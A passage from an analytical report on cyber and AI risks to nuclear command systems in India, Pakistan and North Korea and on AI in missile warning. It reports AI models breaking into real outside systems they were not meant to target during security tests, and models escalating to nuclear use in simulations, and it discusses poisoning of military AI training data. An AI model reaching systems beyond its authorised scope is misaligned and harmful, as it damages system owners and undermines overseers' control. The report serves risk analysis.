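India may be giving up part of the protection it gets from storing warheads apart from missiles. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had about 12 of its 190 warheads deployed, all on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. INS Arihant, India's first ballistic-missile submarine, can carry the same number of short-range missiles. A submarine on patrol can't return to port in a crisis to collect its warheads, so the magazine India's World calls separation at sea "closer to a contradiction". India could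 still lock the weapons and send the codes with the launch order, but the protection would then be largely electronic, and the submarine would have to receive a message before it could launch.

India has begun to store land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which shortens preparation time. An analyst quoted in India's World points to an official video of a 2015 missile test in which the canister stayed sealed until launch. If the canister stays sealed, the crew can't fit a warhead at the last minute. But the test missile had no nuclear warhead, so the video shows only that India could store an armed missile this way.

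Some Indian specialists think outsiders make too much of this. CAPSS (2026), a think tank in New Delhi, objects that people generally take "deployed" to mean that a warhead is fitted to a missile and ready for immediate use, and that press reports confuse this with the normal operation of a submarine. SIPRI's definition also includes warheads kept at bases with operational forces. The objection is fair criticism of some headlines, but less so of SIPRI, which defines its term and writes only that India "may have started" such deployments. The Indian government has not acknowledged any deployments. South Asian Voices (2026) says India's changes are mainly a response to China but inevitably alarm Pakistan.

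SIPRI counts no deployed Pakistani warheads, but Pakistan has the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 km, for use against an invading army. To be useful, the Nasr would have to be moved to the front with its warheads early in a war. The government would then need to stay in radio contact with many small units close to the fighting. If it lost contact, their officers would have nuclear weapons but no instructions as the enemy approached. Pakistan could give them launch authority in advance, but that would increase the risk of unauthorised launch.

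India and Pakistan are so close that they would have little time to sort out a mistake. Islamabad and Delhi are about 700 km apart, and a ballistic missile would cover that distance in six or seven minutes, compared with around 30 minutes between Russia and the United States. Zia Mian, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana, physicists from Pakistan and India, concluded two decades ago that even with a well-functioning early-warning system, leaders in either capital would have hardly any time to decide.

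During the February 2019 crisis, India and Pakistan apparently each suspected the other of preparing for nuclear war. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that his staff needed "a few hours" to convince each side otherwise. Sood suspects some exaggeration. Even so, three hours would be about 25 times as long as the missile's flight. The episode also shows that both governments were prepared to wait.

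### What is known about their networks

India and Pakistan both depend heavily on foreign equipment. According to SIPRI (2026), India was the world's second-largest importer of major arms in 2021–25, with 8.2 per cent of the total, and Pakistan was fifth with 4.2 per cent. India has relied on French and Anglo-French aircraft to carry its nuclear bombs, and Pakistan is moving from French aircraft to the JF-17, which it builds with China, for the same role. Foreign suppliers may therefore be involved in the software and maintenance of these aircraft. The import figures are weak evidence about NC3, though, because they cover every kind of major weapon and both countries build their own nuclear missiles.

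There is little public evidence of intrusions. In 2019 the company that runs India's nuclear power stations first denied and then admitted that malware had infected a computer at the Kudankulam plant. It said the computer was on an office network, separate from the plant's controls. American intelligence documents that the Intercept published in 2016 describe an operation against a Pakistani state telecommunications company, which held papers about a network used by civilian and military leaders. This target was closer to NC3 than the Kudankulam office computer was, but the operation was spying, and the documents don't show that anyone could have blocked or altered a nuclear order.

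Pakistan's former nuclear chief, Khalid Kidwai, has claimed that his country achieved "seamless integration between nuclear strategy and conventional military strategy". Sood considers this self-congratulatory. Kidwai was talking about strategy, not networks, but if the integration extends to communications, it would also be a case of entanglement.

Both countries probably have fewer communication routes than the United States and use less digital equipment. A force with less digital equipment can be harder to hack from abroad, because a remote hacker can do very little to a courier or a field telephone, but having fewer routes can also make the force easier to cut off.

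Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has six digital routes for a launch order, and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of cutting each. If the routes fail independently, the chance of losing all six is 0.2 to the power of six, or about 1 in 15,600. Another country has two older routes, and the attacker has only a 5 per cent chance of cutting each. Again assuming independence, the chance of losing both is 1 in 400, about 39 times higher, even though each route is better protected.

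A common-mode failure, in which one compromise disables all six digital routes, could reverse this. If there were also a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, the country with those routes would be about four times as likely as the other to lose contact with its forces. An old-fashioned system is safer only if it has enough separate routes, or if the modern alternative depends on shared parts.

India's submarines have few communication links. India has relied on a very-low-frequency radio station in Tamil Nadu to reach them underwater, and it began building another in Telangana in 2024.

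In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, in an incident that did not involve hacking. India admitted the mistake two days later and eventually dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. During a war, its leaders might have found it much harder to believe that the launch was an accident.

### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine places it called terrorist sites, then told Pakistan's army that the operation was over unless Pakistan escalated. Three nights of drone and missile attacks followed. On the morning of 10 May India struck nine military airfields, and a ceasefire began that afternoon, about 87 hours after the fighting started.

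Kristensen and Korda write that India struck air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. According to Sood, India maintains that it hit bases that host nuclear assets, while American observers and Pakistani sources reject this. Both accounts could be partly right, since a base may host aircraft that would carry nuclear bombs in wartime without storing the bombs in peacetime. One of the airfields India struck, Chaklala, is in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that runs Pakistan's arsenal. That attack, carried out with missiles rather than malicious code, is the closest the fighting is known to have come to Pakistan's NC3.

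On 9 May reports reached Washington that Pakistan was about to convene its National Command Authority. Vice-President JD Vance had said the day before that the war was none of America's business, but he then called India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation. On 10 May Pakistan's defence minister said that no such meeting had taken place. Sood regards the reported meeting as the only apparent nuclear gesture of the conflict. The unconfirmed reports may have helped to change American policy within a day, whether or not Pakistan intended them to.

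The cyber operations seem to have done much less, though SIPRI calls them the first that the two countries openly made part of an armed conflict. Public reports mostly concern websites. Cyber police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted attacks, of which they said 150 succeeded. Pakistani media also reported that a cyberattack had shut down 70 per cent of India's power grid, but the Indian government denied it and there was no sign of a blackout on that scale.

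False stories were a bigger problem. Wan describes broadcasters on both sides using AI-generated material to report captured territory and successful attacks on strategic targets. India's most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, said his forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering fake news. One rumour was that India had hit a nuclear store in Pakistan's Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. The Indian air force denied attacking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

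Wan thinks this disinformation could easily have led to a longer war, and possibly a nuclear confrontation. He relies partly on the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar for his view that the fighting extended across several domains. SIPRI had similarly warned in 2025 that attacks on nuclear-related sites and disinformation by third parties "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* quotes this warning, though its headline is stronger than SIPRI's wording. In their 2026 Yearbook chapter, Kristensen and Korda stress that both governments deliberately kept the conflict conventional, but still consider rapid escalation a serious danger.

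The false stories mainly deceived the public. Military leaders had their own radars and reports, and the two armies' operations chiefs could still telephone each other, as they did on the afternoon of the ceasefire. Disinformation could have affected the leaders indirectly, by creating public pressure to retaliate or by hiding a real event among invented ones. But there is no public evidence that disinformation entered an early-warning system or altered an order.

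No one has reported an intrusion into India's or Pakistan's NC3, though neither government would be likely to announce one. Everything that became public involved missiles, website attacks or false news reports, none of which required access to nuclear command. The conflict is fairly good evidence that both governments can show restraint amid confusion, but it provides almost no evidence of how well their command networks would withstand an attack.

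China's part in the conflict may matter more for the future. Sood cites early assessments that China gave Pakistan real-time help with warning, targeting and coordination. If these are right, Pakistani commanders got some of their information through Chinese systems whose security they couldn't easily check. An Indian attempt to interfere with that information might also have drawn China into the conflict. Sood mentions cyberattacks on nuclear command networks only briefly, in a list of new technologies that could upset deterrence.

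### North Korea's single commander

Kim Jong Un alone can order the use of North Korea's nuclear weapons, so he needs a way to threaten retaliation even if an enemy kills him or cuts him off from his forces. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) considers several solutions. Kim could prepare an order in advance, name a successor, or let officers decide how to carry out a strike he has already ordered. He could also authorise officers, perhaps only those with short-range weapons, to fire if they lose contact with him. But a named successor might become a rival, and Kim replaces his senior commanders so often that he probably doesn't trust them with much discretion.

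A September 2022 law suggests that Kim chose the prepared order. It gives him "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* explains that the law also provides, for the first time, that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the law's conditions for nuclear use, which include an actual or imminent attack on the nuclear command body.

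North Korea's law doesn't specify what kind of attack would endanger the command system. A cyberattack could qualify, although the drafters were probably thinking of South Korean and American plans to kill the leadership with missiles. North Korea may want its enemies to be unsure which attacks would qualify.

The law also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons, so "automatically" need not mean that a machine would fire them. 38 North concludes that people would remain involved but that the survivors probably would not reconsider the plan. State media have since reported exercises with a management system called "nuclear trigger", without explaining how it works. Outsiders know much less about it than about Russia's Perimeter system, which a former insider described in some detail.

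Disabling such a centralised command could make a launch more likely. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a crisis that Kim will order a nuclear strike, and an enemy then cuts his communications. His forces will probably do nothing, but there is a 20 per cent chance that officers will conclude that an attack on the leadership has begun and carry out the plan. The operation would succeed in most cases, but it would raise the chance of a nuclear strike from 5 to 20 per cent.

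If war had already made a strike 60 per cent likely, the same operation would lower the chance to 20 per cent. An attacker would therefore have to judge correctly what Kim was about to do and what his officers would do without him. Kim might also fire early if he suspected he was about to lose contact. If he ordered a strike and then changed his mind, he would need working communications to cancel it.

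North Korea's isolation gives hackers few ways in, but its public internet also has very few links to the outside world. In early 2022 an American hacker told *Wired* that he had repeatedly knocked it offline by himself. The case shows how easily a small network can fail. But he had no access to military networks, and the nuclear forces presumably don't depend on the public internet, so it doesn't show how Kim would send a launch order.

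### Foreign parts in a North Korean rocket

The main physical evidence about North Korea's exposure is the debris of the Unha-3, a rocket launched in 2012. Unal and Lewis infer from its foreign parts that the missile programme is open to infiltration through its suppliers. UN sanctions did not restrict most of those parts. UN investigators who examined the Unha-3 and another rocket launched in 2016 also found foreign pressure transmitters and a filter that protects a camera from electrical interference.

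The reported American sabotage of North Korean launches suggests that someone had a motive to tamper with such parts, and Unal and Lewis cite a report that President George W. Bush ordered a study of the programme's supply chain. But the debris supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. A filter of this kind normally contains no software, so nobody could hide malicious code in it. A saboteur could make it fail, or make a pressure transmitter give false readings, but this would be ordinary sabotage and would not give access to a network.

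A saboteur would also have to get the altered part into the right rocket. Suppose a company sells 10,000 pressure transmitters and ten of them end up in North Korea. If someone secretly altered 100 of the 10,000 at random, North Korea would have only about a 10 per cent chance of receiving even one, and nearly all the altered parts would go to other customers. An intelligence agency that knew which shipment was going to North Korea could do far better. The case for supply-chain exposure therefore depends on how well outsiders know North Korea's smuggling networks, and the debris provides no evidence of that.

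The Unha-3 was a satellite launcher, not a nuclear weapon, although it used similar technology. South Korea's defence ministry examined the wreckage and reported in 2013 that North Korea had made most of the key parts itself. North Korea has introduced several new missiles since then, and none of the debris came from its command system. North Korea has probably used imported electronics in its rockets, but the evidence does not show whether an attacker could use them to reach its nuclear weapons or NC3.

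Israel, the remaining nuclear-armed state, is almost absent from this literature. It does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it publishes no nuclear doctrine or account of its command system.

| State | How command is built | What looks exposed | What the state has admitted | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Prime minister's Political Council; Strategic Forces Command carries out orders | Links to submarines; possibly imported equipment | Accidental missile launch in 2022; malware at a civil plant in 2019; nothing specific on NC3 | Thin; outside estimates and Indian commentary |
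| Pakistan | National Command Authority; strong military influence | Links to short-range missile units; possibly Chinese equipment and data | No specific weakness | Thin; some former insiders, and critical accounts from India |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un alone; strike plan prepared in advance | Dependence on one leader; possibly imported parts | No specific weakness, though the 2022 law shows concern about attacks on command | Thinnest of the three; official statements, rocket debris and inference |

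## How AI changes the threat

The 2018 assessments contain little about artificial intelligence. Unal and Lewis warned briefly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, and about the complexity AI would add to systems that were already hard to understand. Both warnings concerned AI that a government might install in its own nuclear forces. But attackers can also use AI to find and exploit software flaws, and almost anyone can use it to make fakes that add to confusion in a crisis.

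The evidence differs widely across AI-related threats. By late 2026, AI-assisted hacking was well documented, but hardly any of the evidence came from military networks. Worries about AI inside NC3 rest mostly on reasoning, a few experiments and experience with older kinds of automation. Fakes have already circulated during a conflict between two nuclear-armed states, but they mainly misled the public.

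### AI inside the warning system

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, SIPRI, June 2025) concentrates on AI outside nuclear systems, such as software that advises commanders in a conventional war. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, October 2025) also covers AI within NC3, where it might help to detect attacks, choose targets and present information to leaders.

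AI's main attraction is speed, because software that sorts satellite and radar data faster than people can might give leaders more time to think. It might also report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Making the software more sensitive reduces missed attacks but usually causes more false alarms, because fainter signs of a missile are easier to confuse with something harmless. Su and colleagues think that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push governments to automate more, and that this would be especially dangerous with immature systems.

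Developers have little data for training or testing software that judges an enemy's intentions. Rocket launches are common, so there is plenty of data on what they look like, but nuclear crises are rare, and no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another. Even a program that correctly judged the enemy's intentions in 20 past crises could have a 14 per cent chance of misjudging the next one, because a program with that error rate would pass all 20 tests about 5 per cent of the time (0.86 to the power of 20).

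Su and colleagues cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as a warning about immature automation. It also illustrates the shortage of data, because the satellites were new and their designers had little experience of how sunlit clouds would register on the sensors. Simulated attacks can fill some of the gap, but they reflect their designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. Governments can also use simpler software or leave the judgement to people, so the October report goes too far when it says that the shortage compels them to rely on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text.

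An attacker might also corrupt the training data. This would be a form of supply-chain compromise, since the tampering happens before the software enters service. Inspectors can read ordinary software line by line, at least in principle, but a trained model consists largely of numbers whose effects even its developers struggle to explain. A few false examples could have a large effect where genuine ones are scarce. The concern is reasonable, but Su and colleagues give no example of this happening to a military system.

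Once the software is running, an attacker might trick it into a wrong assessment, extract secrets from it or disable it at a critical moment, according to SIPRI's June paper.

AI could weaken dual phenomenology too. If a single program interprets both the satellite and the radar readings, a flaw in that program could distort both interpretations at once. A government could reduce this danger by using a separate program for each kind of sensor, or by letting officers see the readings before software combines them.

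### Whether a human decision is enough

Several governments have promised that a person will always decide on nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article by Isabelle Williams, argues that this isn't enough. If leaders depend on AI to assess a threat, or if AI has sped up events so much that they can't keep up without it, it is unclear how much control they really have.

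The argument is a good one, though leaders have always depended on machines to warn them of a missile attack. In 1980 officers recognised that the missile counts were false partly because they could compare them with the satellite and radar readings. That check will be harder if software has already combined the readings into one conclusion and can't show how it did so.

SIPRI's June paper points out that people may fail to check a machine even when they understand how it works, because they have too little time or too much data. It cites experience with the Patriot air-defence missile, whose crews in Iraq in 2003 shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly identified as missiles, killing three airmen. This is fairly strong evidence, because the crews did much the same job as warning officers, with even less time.

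A more accurate AI system can send more false warnings to the leadership if officers trust it more and catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the present software wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 suspicious events, and officers catch nine out of ten of these errors. The leadership then receives a false warning in one of every 10,000 events. A new AI system makes half as many errors, one in 2,000, but officers trust it more and catch only half of them. The leadership now receives a false warning in one of every 4,000 events, two and a half times as often as before. At that catch rate, the new system would have to make only a fifth as many errors as the old one to keep false warnings at their earlier rate.

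Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, says the danger of trusting AI without checking the underlying intelligence has already appeared in conventional war. Agahi's example is the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were using AI in that war, which greatly sped up target identification. But bad intelligence has led to such strikes without AI, so the case is better evidence of the need to check intelligence than of a fault peculiar to AI.

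Experiments with AI advice are harder to apply. The June paper says that in a 2024 study language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants. But the study it cites, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, had no human participants. They tested five models, each time putting copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries. All five models escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models dated from 2023 and were far less capable than those of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model would advise.

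The same paper argues that AI is better at calculating where a missile will land than at working out what an enemy intends, and that for now it can't doubt a warning as Petrov did. The point about doubt already looks dated, because a current model might well question a report of only five missiles, though it would still lack any evidence about the enemy's intentions that nobody had collected.

### What governments have disclosed

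The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls AI in nuclear operations "an emerging reality" and points to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where armed forces already use AI for intelligence, targeting and advice. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses at the Pentagon are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both descriptions can be right, because AI that analyses intelligence for a conventional war may also shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis.

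Scharre and Depp mention one use of AI in NC3 itself, for cybersecurity. Agahi describes two American projects on missile warning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, and is meant to reduce false alarms. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project would give AI any part in ordering a launch, but the second would use AI at the point where separate sources of warning are combined.

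Agahi adds that AI could detect faulty sensors from odd patterns in their readings. The broken chip of 1980 was in communications equipment, not a sensor, but similar software might have detected that its numbers made no sense.

Russia has made the most direct statement about AI in a nuclear force. In December 2024 the commander of its land-based missiles, Sergei Karakaev, said in an interview that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the AI his forces were introducing for some routine operations had not been fully studied. His statement, which Su and colleagues translate, confirms that the force is adopting some AI, but not that any of it is in the command system. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself, though automating a weapon need not affect who orders its use.

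Britain's Ministry of Defence told a member of the House of Lords in 2025 that it was doing research to understand and reduce the risks of AI in NC3. China is building better radars and warning satellites, but Su and colleagues find no direct link between AI and the early-warning systems that would support launch on warning. There are signs that AI has helped with missile production in India. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have not taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear forces.

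This evidence is limited. It shows that at least the United States is working on AI for missile warning, and it gives no reason to think that any state has let AI decide whether to launch. But a government could have gone much further in secret, and outsiders would probably not know.

### AI-enabled weapons aimed at nuclear command

AI can also threaten NC3 from outside, as part of non-nuclear weapons. SIPRI's June paper describes a scenario in which a state uses AI for a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if the attack were aimed at its nuclear deterrent. This is Acton's entanglement argument, and AI adds to it mainly by making the attack easier or more tempting.

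Su and colleagues think AI could give poorer countries, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an enemy's command system. They suggest that if Japan came to doubt American protection, it might develop cyber and electronic weapons that could be used against a rival's radars and communications. China or North Korea might see this as preparation for war. In a regional crisis, governments would also have one more country's operations to interpret.

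The best wartime evidence comes from Ukraine. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and bombers in 2024 and 2025. AI guidance helps a drone recognise its target when jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Its contribution is difficult to judge because the drones in the June 2025 attack had only a short distance to fly.

Fear of AI may change nuclear forces before AI itself does. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile missiles. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, raised a similar concern about American submarines and recommended mobile land-based missiles as insurance. A government that expects to lose its weapons may adopt launch on warning, which makes any error in its warning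 system more dangerous. According to the June paper, large and varied arsenals should survive these developments in the near term, but small ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, are at greater risk.

An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But radar can't detect what is inside a warhead, and faster software wouldn't change that, so Pakistan could be sure only when the missile landed.

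### AI-assisted hacking in late 2026

In a May 2025 assessment, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected the most important change to come from AI that helps people find software flaws and ways to exploit them. It thought that by 2027 such tools would almost certainly lead to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's cyber agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers combine cheap AI models with software originally written for testing an organisation's own defences. One of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The tools are fast, thorough and cheap to run. They are easy to detect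 because they are noisy, but the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier.

NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals.

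AI is also finding software flaws faster. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials took a surge in the flaws software makers were finding as a sign of AI's effect, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the report three weeks later if attackers were mostly using AI on weaknesses that people already knew about.

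AI models have also broken into systems that nobody meant them to attack. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests in the summer. Most got in using basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

On 1 December, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that advanced AI had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and that the test contained no planted flaws. One model broke into the test's well-defended network on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The NCSC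 now considers any organisation's risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

### Isolated and custom-built systems

Most of this evidence comes from networks that attackers can reach over the internet and that run widely available software. The central parts of NC3 mostly cannot be reached over the internet and mostly do not run such software.

| Evidence | What it means for isolated, custom-built military systems |
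|---|---|
| Rise in AI-assisted attacks | Little for the core; more for contractors and civilian suppliers |
| Surge in newly found flaws | Relevant where a system contains commercial software |
| AI models reaching real systems during tests | Little about well-defended targets, because most got in by basic means |
| AI models solving the hardest test range | The most relevant, because strong defences and the lack of a planted flaw did not stop them |

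An attack on an isolated system has several steps, and AI does not help equally with all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 50 chance of getting into the network, a 1 in 5 chance of finding a usable flaw in unfamiliar software, and a 1 in 10 chance of staying hidden until a crisis. The chance of managing all three is 1 in 2,500. If AI made it certain that the attacker would find a flaw, the chance would rise fivefold to 1 in 500, but most attempts would still fail because the attacker couldn't get in or stay hidden. If using AI also made the attacker easier to detect, and the chance of staying hidden fell to 1 in 50, the overall chance would go back to 1 in 2,500.

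Lindsay's reasons for thinking such operations difficult therefore still apply. He stressed the specialist knowledge and long preparation they require. The important change is that AI makes much of that knowledge easier to acquire. It can also read and compare design documents stolen from a contractor far faster than a team of analysts, so an attacker can learn more from them. An attacker would still have to obtain the documents and rehearse against equipment that is not for sale. Intelligence agencies are better placed to do this than criminals, and states are already behind much of the serious hacking. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were linked to about three-quarters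 of them.

AI probably increases the danger more at the edges of nuclear command, such as power supplies, contractors' networks and shared communications, than at its core. Intrusions there that are easy to mount and easy to detect are a poor way to disable a deterrent in secret, the danger Gartzke and Lindsay feared most, but they are quite likely to alarm the victim, as Acton feared. If a government found ten intruders near its nuclear forces during a crisis, instead of the one it would once have found, it would have more chances to mistake a criminal's work for its main rival's.

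In the summer's tests, the models entered systems that their operators had not chosen as targets. If that happened to a military contractor during a crisis, the victim would look for a motive behind an intrusion that no government had ordered, and might dismiss a truthful explanation as an excuse.

### Faster repairs and slow certification

Defenders have the same tools. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the project that maintains the core of the widely used Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin reported in September that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because organisations can't yet rely on AI to defend their systems without supervision.

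Finding flaws faster helps nuclear weapons systems less than most other systems, because their flaws are harder to repair. Engineers have to show that a repair won't stop a weapon from working or make it unsafe, and the system may be on a submarine at sea. The delay can be very long, as with the missile-defence flaw left open since 1990.

Attackers can study a published software fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. If this takes them 60 days, an office that installs the fix after 10 days is never exposed, while a certified military system that installs it after 300 days is exposed for 240. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the office is exposed for 9 days and the military system for 299. In this example, AI lengthens the military system's exposure by about a quarter, but most of that exposure comes from slow repairs. The number of flaws may matter more, because twice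 as many flaws in the system's commercial parts would mean twice as many long periods of exposure. An attacker would still need a way to reach the system.

Helping to write machine-checked software is a more promising use of AI for nuclear command. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, such as never letting one part read another part's data, and a separate program checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its proof took specialists about 20 years of combined work. In the 2010s a Pentagon research programme put seL4 on a pilotless helicopter and gave professional hackers control of a less important part of its computer system. They couldn't get from there into the flight controls. AI can now write many such proofs, which should make the method practical for far more software.

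Formal verification suits nuclear command quite well, because some of its programs are small and rarely change, so a proof stays valid for years. It also fits the preference for simpler systems that Lin expressed in 2021. But a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to specify. It can't show that a satellite is reporting a real missile, that nobody has altered a chip, or that an officer will question a doubtful warning. The new software would also have to pass certification and run for years alongside old equipment that has no such proof.

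The AI that the Pentagon is bringing into NC3 cybersecurity may detect intruders that people would miss, but it also adds another AI system that intruders could try to deceive. If it wrongly reported an intrusion during a crisis, officers might start to doubt a command network that was working properly.

### Fakes in a crisis

The 2018 studies emphasized the danger of false data in military systems more than that of false stories in public. The emphasis had widened by October 2025, when Su and colleagues wrote that AI-made fakes from the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan pointed to possible nuclear consequences even where no nuclear system contains AI.

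Disinformation is a less direct danger than spoofing because a fake video can't make a radar report a missile. It would have to affect leaders through their advisers, the news or public anger, and somebody may check it at each stage. But disinformation is much easier to produce and needs no access to a military network. The people who make it may not know how close they are bringing two governments to war.

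An imitation of a leader's voice could be more dangerous. The idea goes back at least to the Cold War programme Canopy Wing, but AI has made convincing imitations easy to make. Launch crews should not be fooled, because they check codes, but diplomacy is less protected. In the South Asian crises of 2019 and 2025, American officials tried to calm the two sides by phone, and calls arranged in a hurry may depend partly on recognising the person at the other end.

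In *Lost Signals*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines that governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The link between Washington and Moscow has always carried text instead of speech, so a fake voice would be no use on it, but an intruder could still send a false message. After a week of convincing fakes, leaders might also dismiss a genuine message saying that a launch had been an accident.

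## How far the studies' agreement counts as evidence

Most of the think-tank researchers and academics agree that cyberattacks add to the risk of nuclear war. Outsiders can't inspect the systems, so agreement among specialists is one of the few kinds of evidence they have. That agreement is weaker evidence if the specialists read the same documents, sat on the same panels or would have reached the same conclusion whatever they found.

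### The methods side by side

| | Unal and Lewis, 2018 | Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018 | SIPRI's studies, 2019–2026 | Lindsay, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source base | Public documents, press reports and earlier research | The same, plus advice from former officials | Official statements, scholarly writing and public incidents | Theories of deterrence and published cases |
| Countries covered | Mostly the United States | The United States | Mainly China, Russia and the United States; all nine nuclear-armed states in the work on AI | Nine nuclear-armed states and Iran, briefly |
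| Experts consulted | One meeting of nuclear, cyber and AI specialists | A study group of 33, which met twice | Specialists from several regions, including China and Russia | Participants in a workshop |
| Scenarios or incidents | Thirteen exposed areas, with incidents as examples | Four scenarios, with precedents | Mostly incidents and doctrines | 21 routes to nuclear use |
| Probability | In words | In words | In words | In words, with a rating for each route |
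| Funding | Stanley Foundation, as partner | MacArthur Foundation, Carnegie Corporation and others | Carnegie Corporation, German Foreign Office and others | MacArthur Foundation, for the workshop |

None of these studies tested a system or put a number on the danger. People with much better access also had difficulty measuring it. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) reports the work of a task force that advised the Pentagon for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings, many from officials. Its members looked for a direct measure of how secure a system was and found none in the Pentagon or in industry.

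The think tanks were right to be wary of numbers, but the words they use for likelihood are hard to compare. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call all four of their scenarios plausible. Lindsay calls only four of his 21 routes plausible and still considers all four very unlikely. Two readers of these studies could form quite different ideas of the risk, even though the authors seem to agree.

The funding overlaps too. The MacArthur Foundation supported both the NTI's study and Lindsay's workshop, and the Carnegie Corporation supported the NTI and SIPRI's earlier work on AI. Nothing suggests that a funder influenced a finding. But foundations that want to reduce nuclear risks fund people to look for them, and few researchers have set out to test whether the cyber danger is exaggerated. Kroenig and Massa, who question how dangerous entanglement is, are among the exceptions.

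### Three shared conclusions

The studies largely agree that nobody can rule out that an intruder has compromised a nuclear weapons system, that false warnings and lost confidence are a bigger danger than a hacker who launches a missile, and that better computer security won't be enough to remove the risk.

Almost everyone accepts that nuclear command systems could be compromised, including people who think the systems are well protected. Des Browne, a co-chair of the NTI's study group, told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2017) that nuclear weapons were among the most highly secured systems, but that nobody could give complete assurance about any computer. NTI's *Risky Business* makes the same point in nearly the same terms. Even the Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which expresses confidence in the American command system, mentions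 "potential vulnerabilities". Agreement that a compromise is possible doesn't help to settle how likely it is, which is what the dispute is about.

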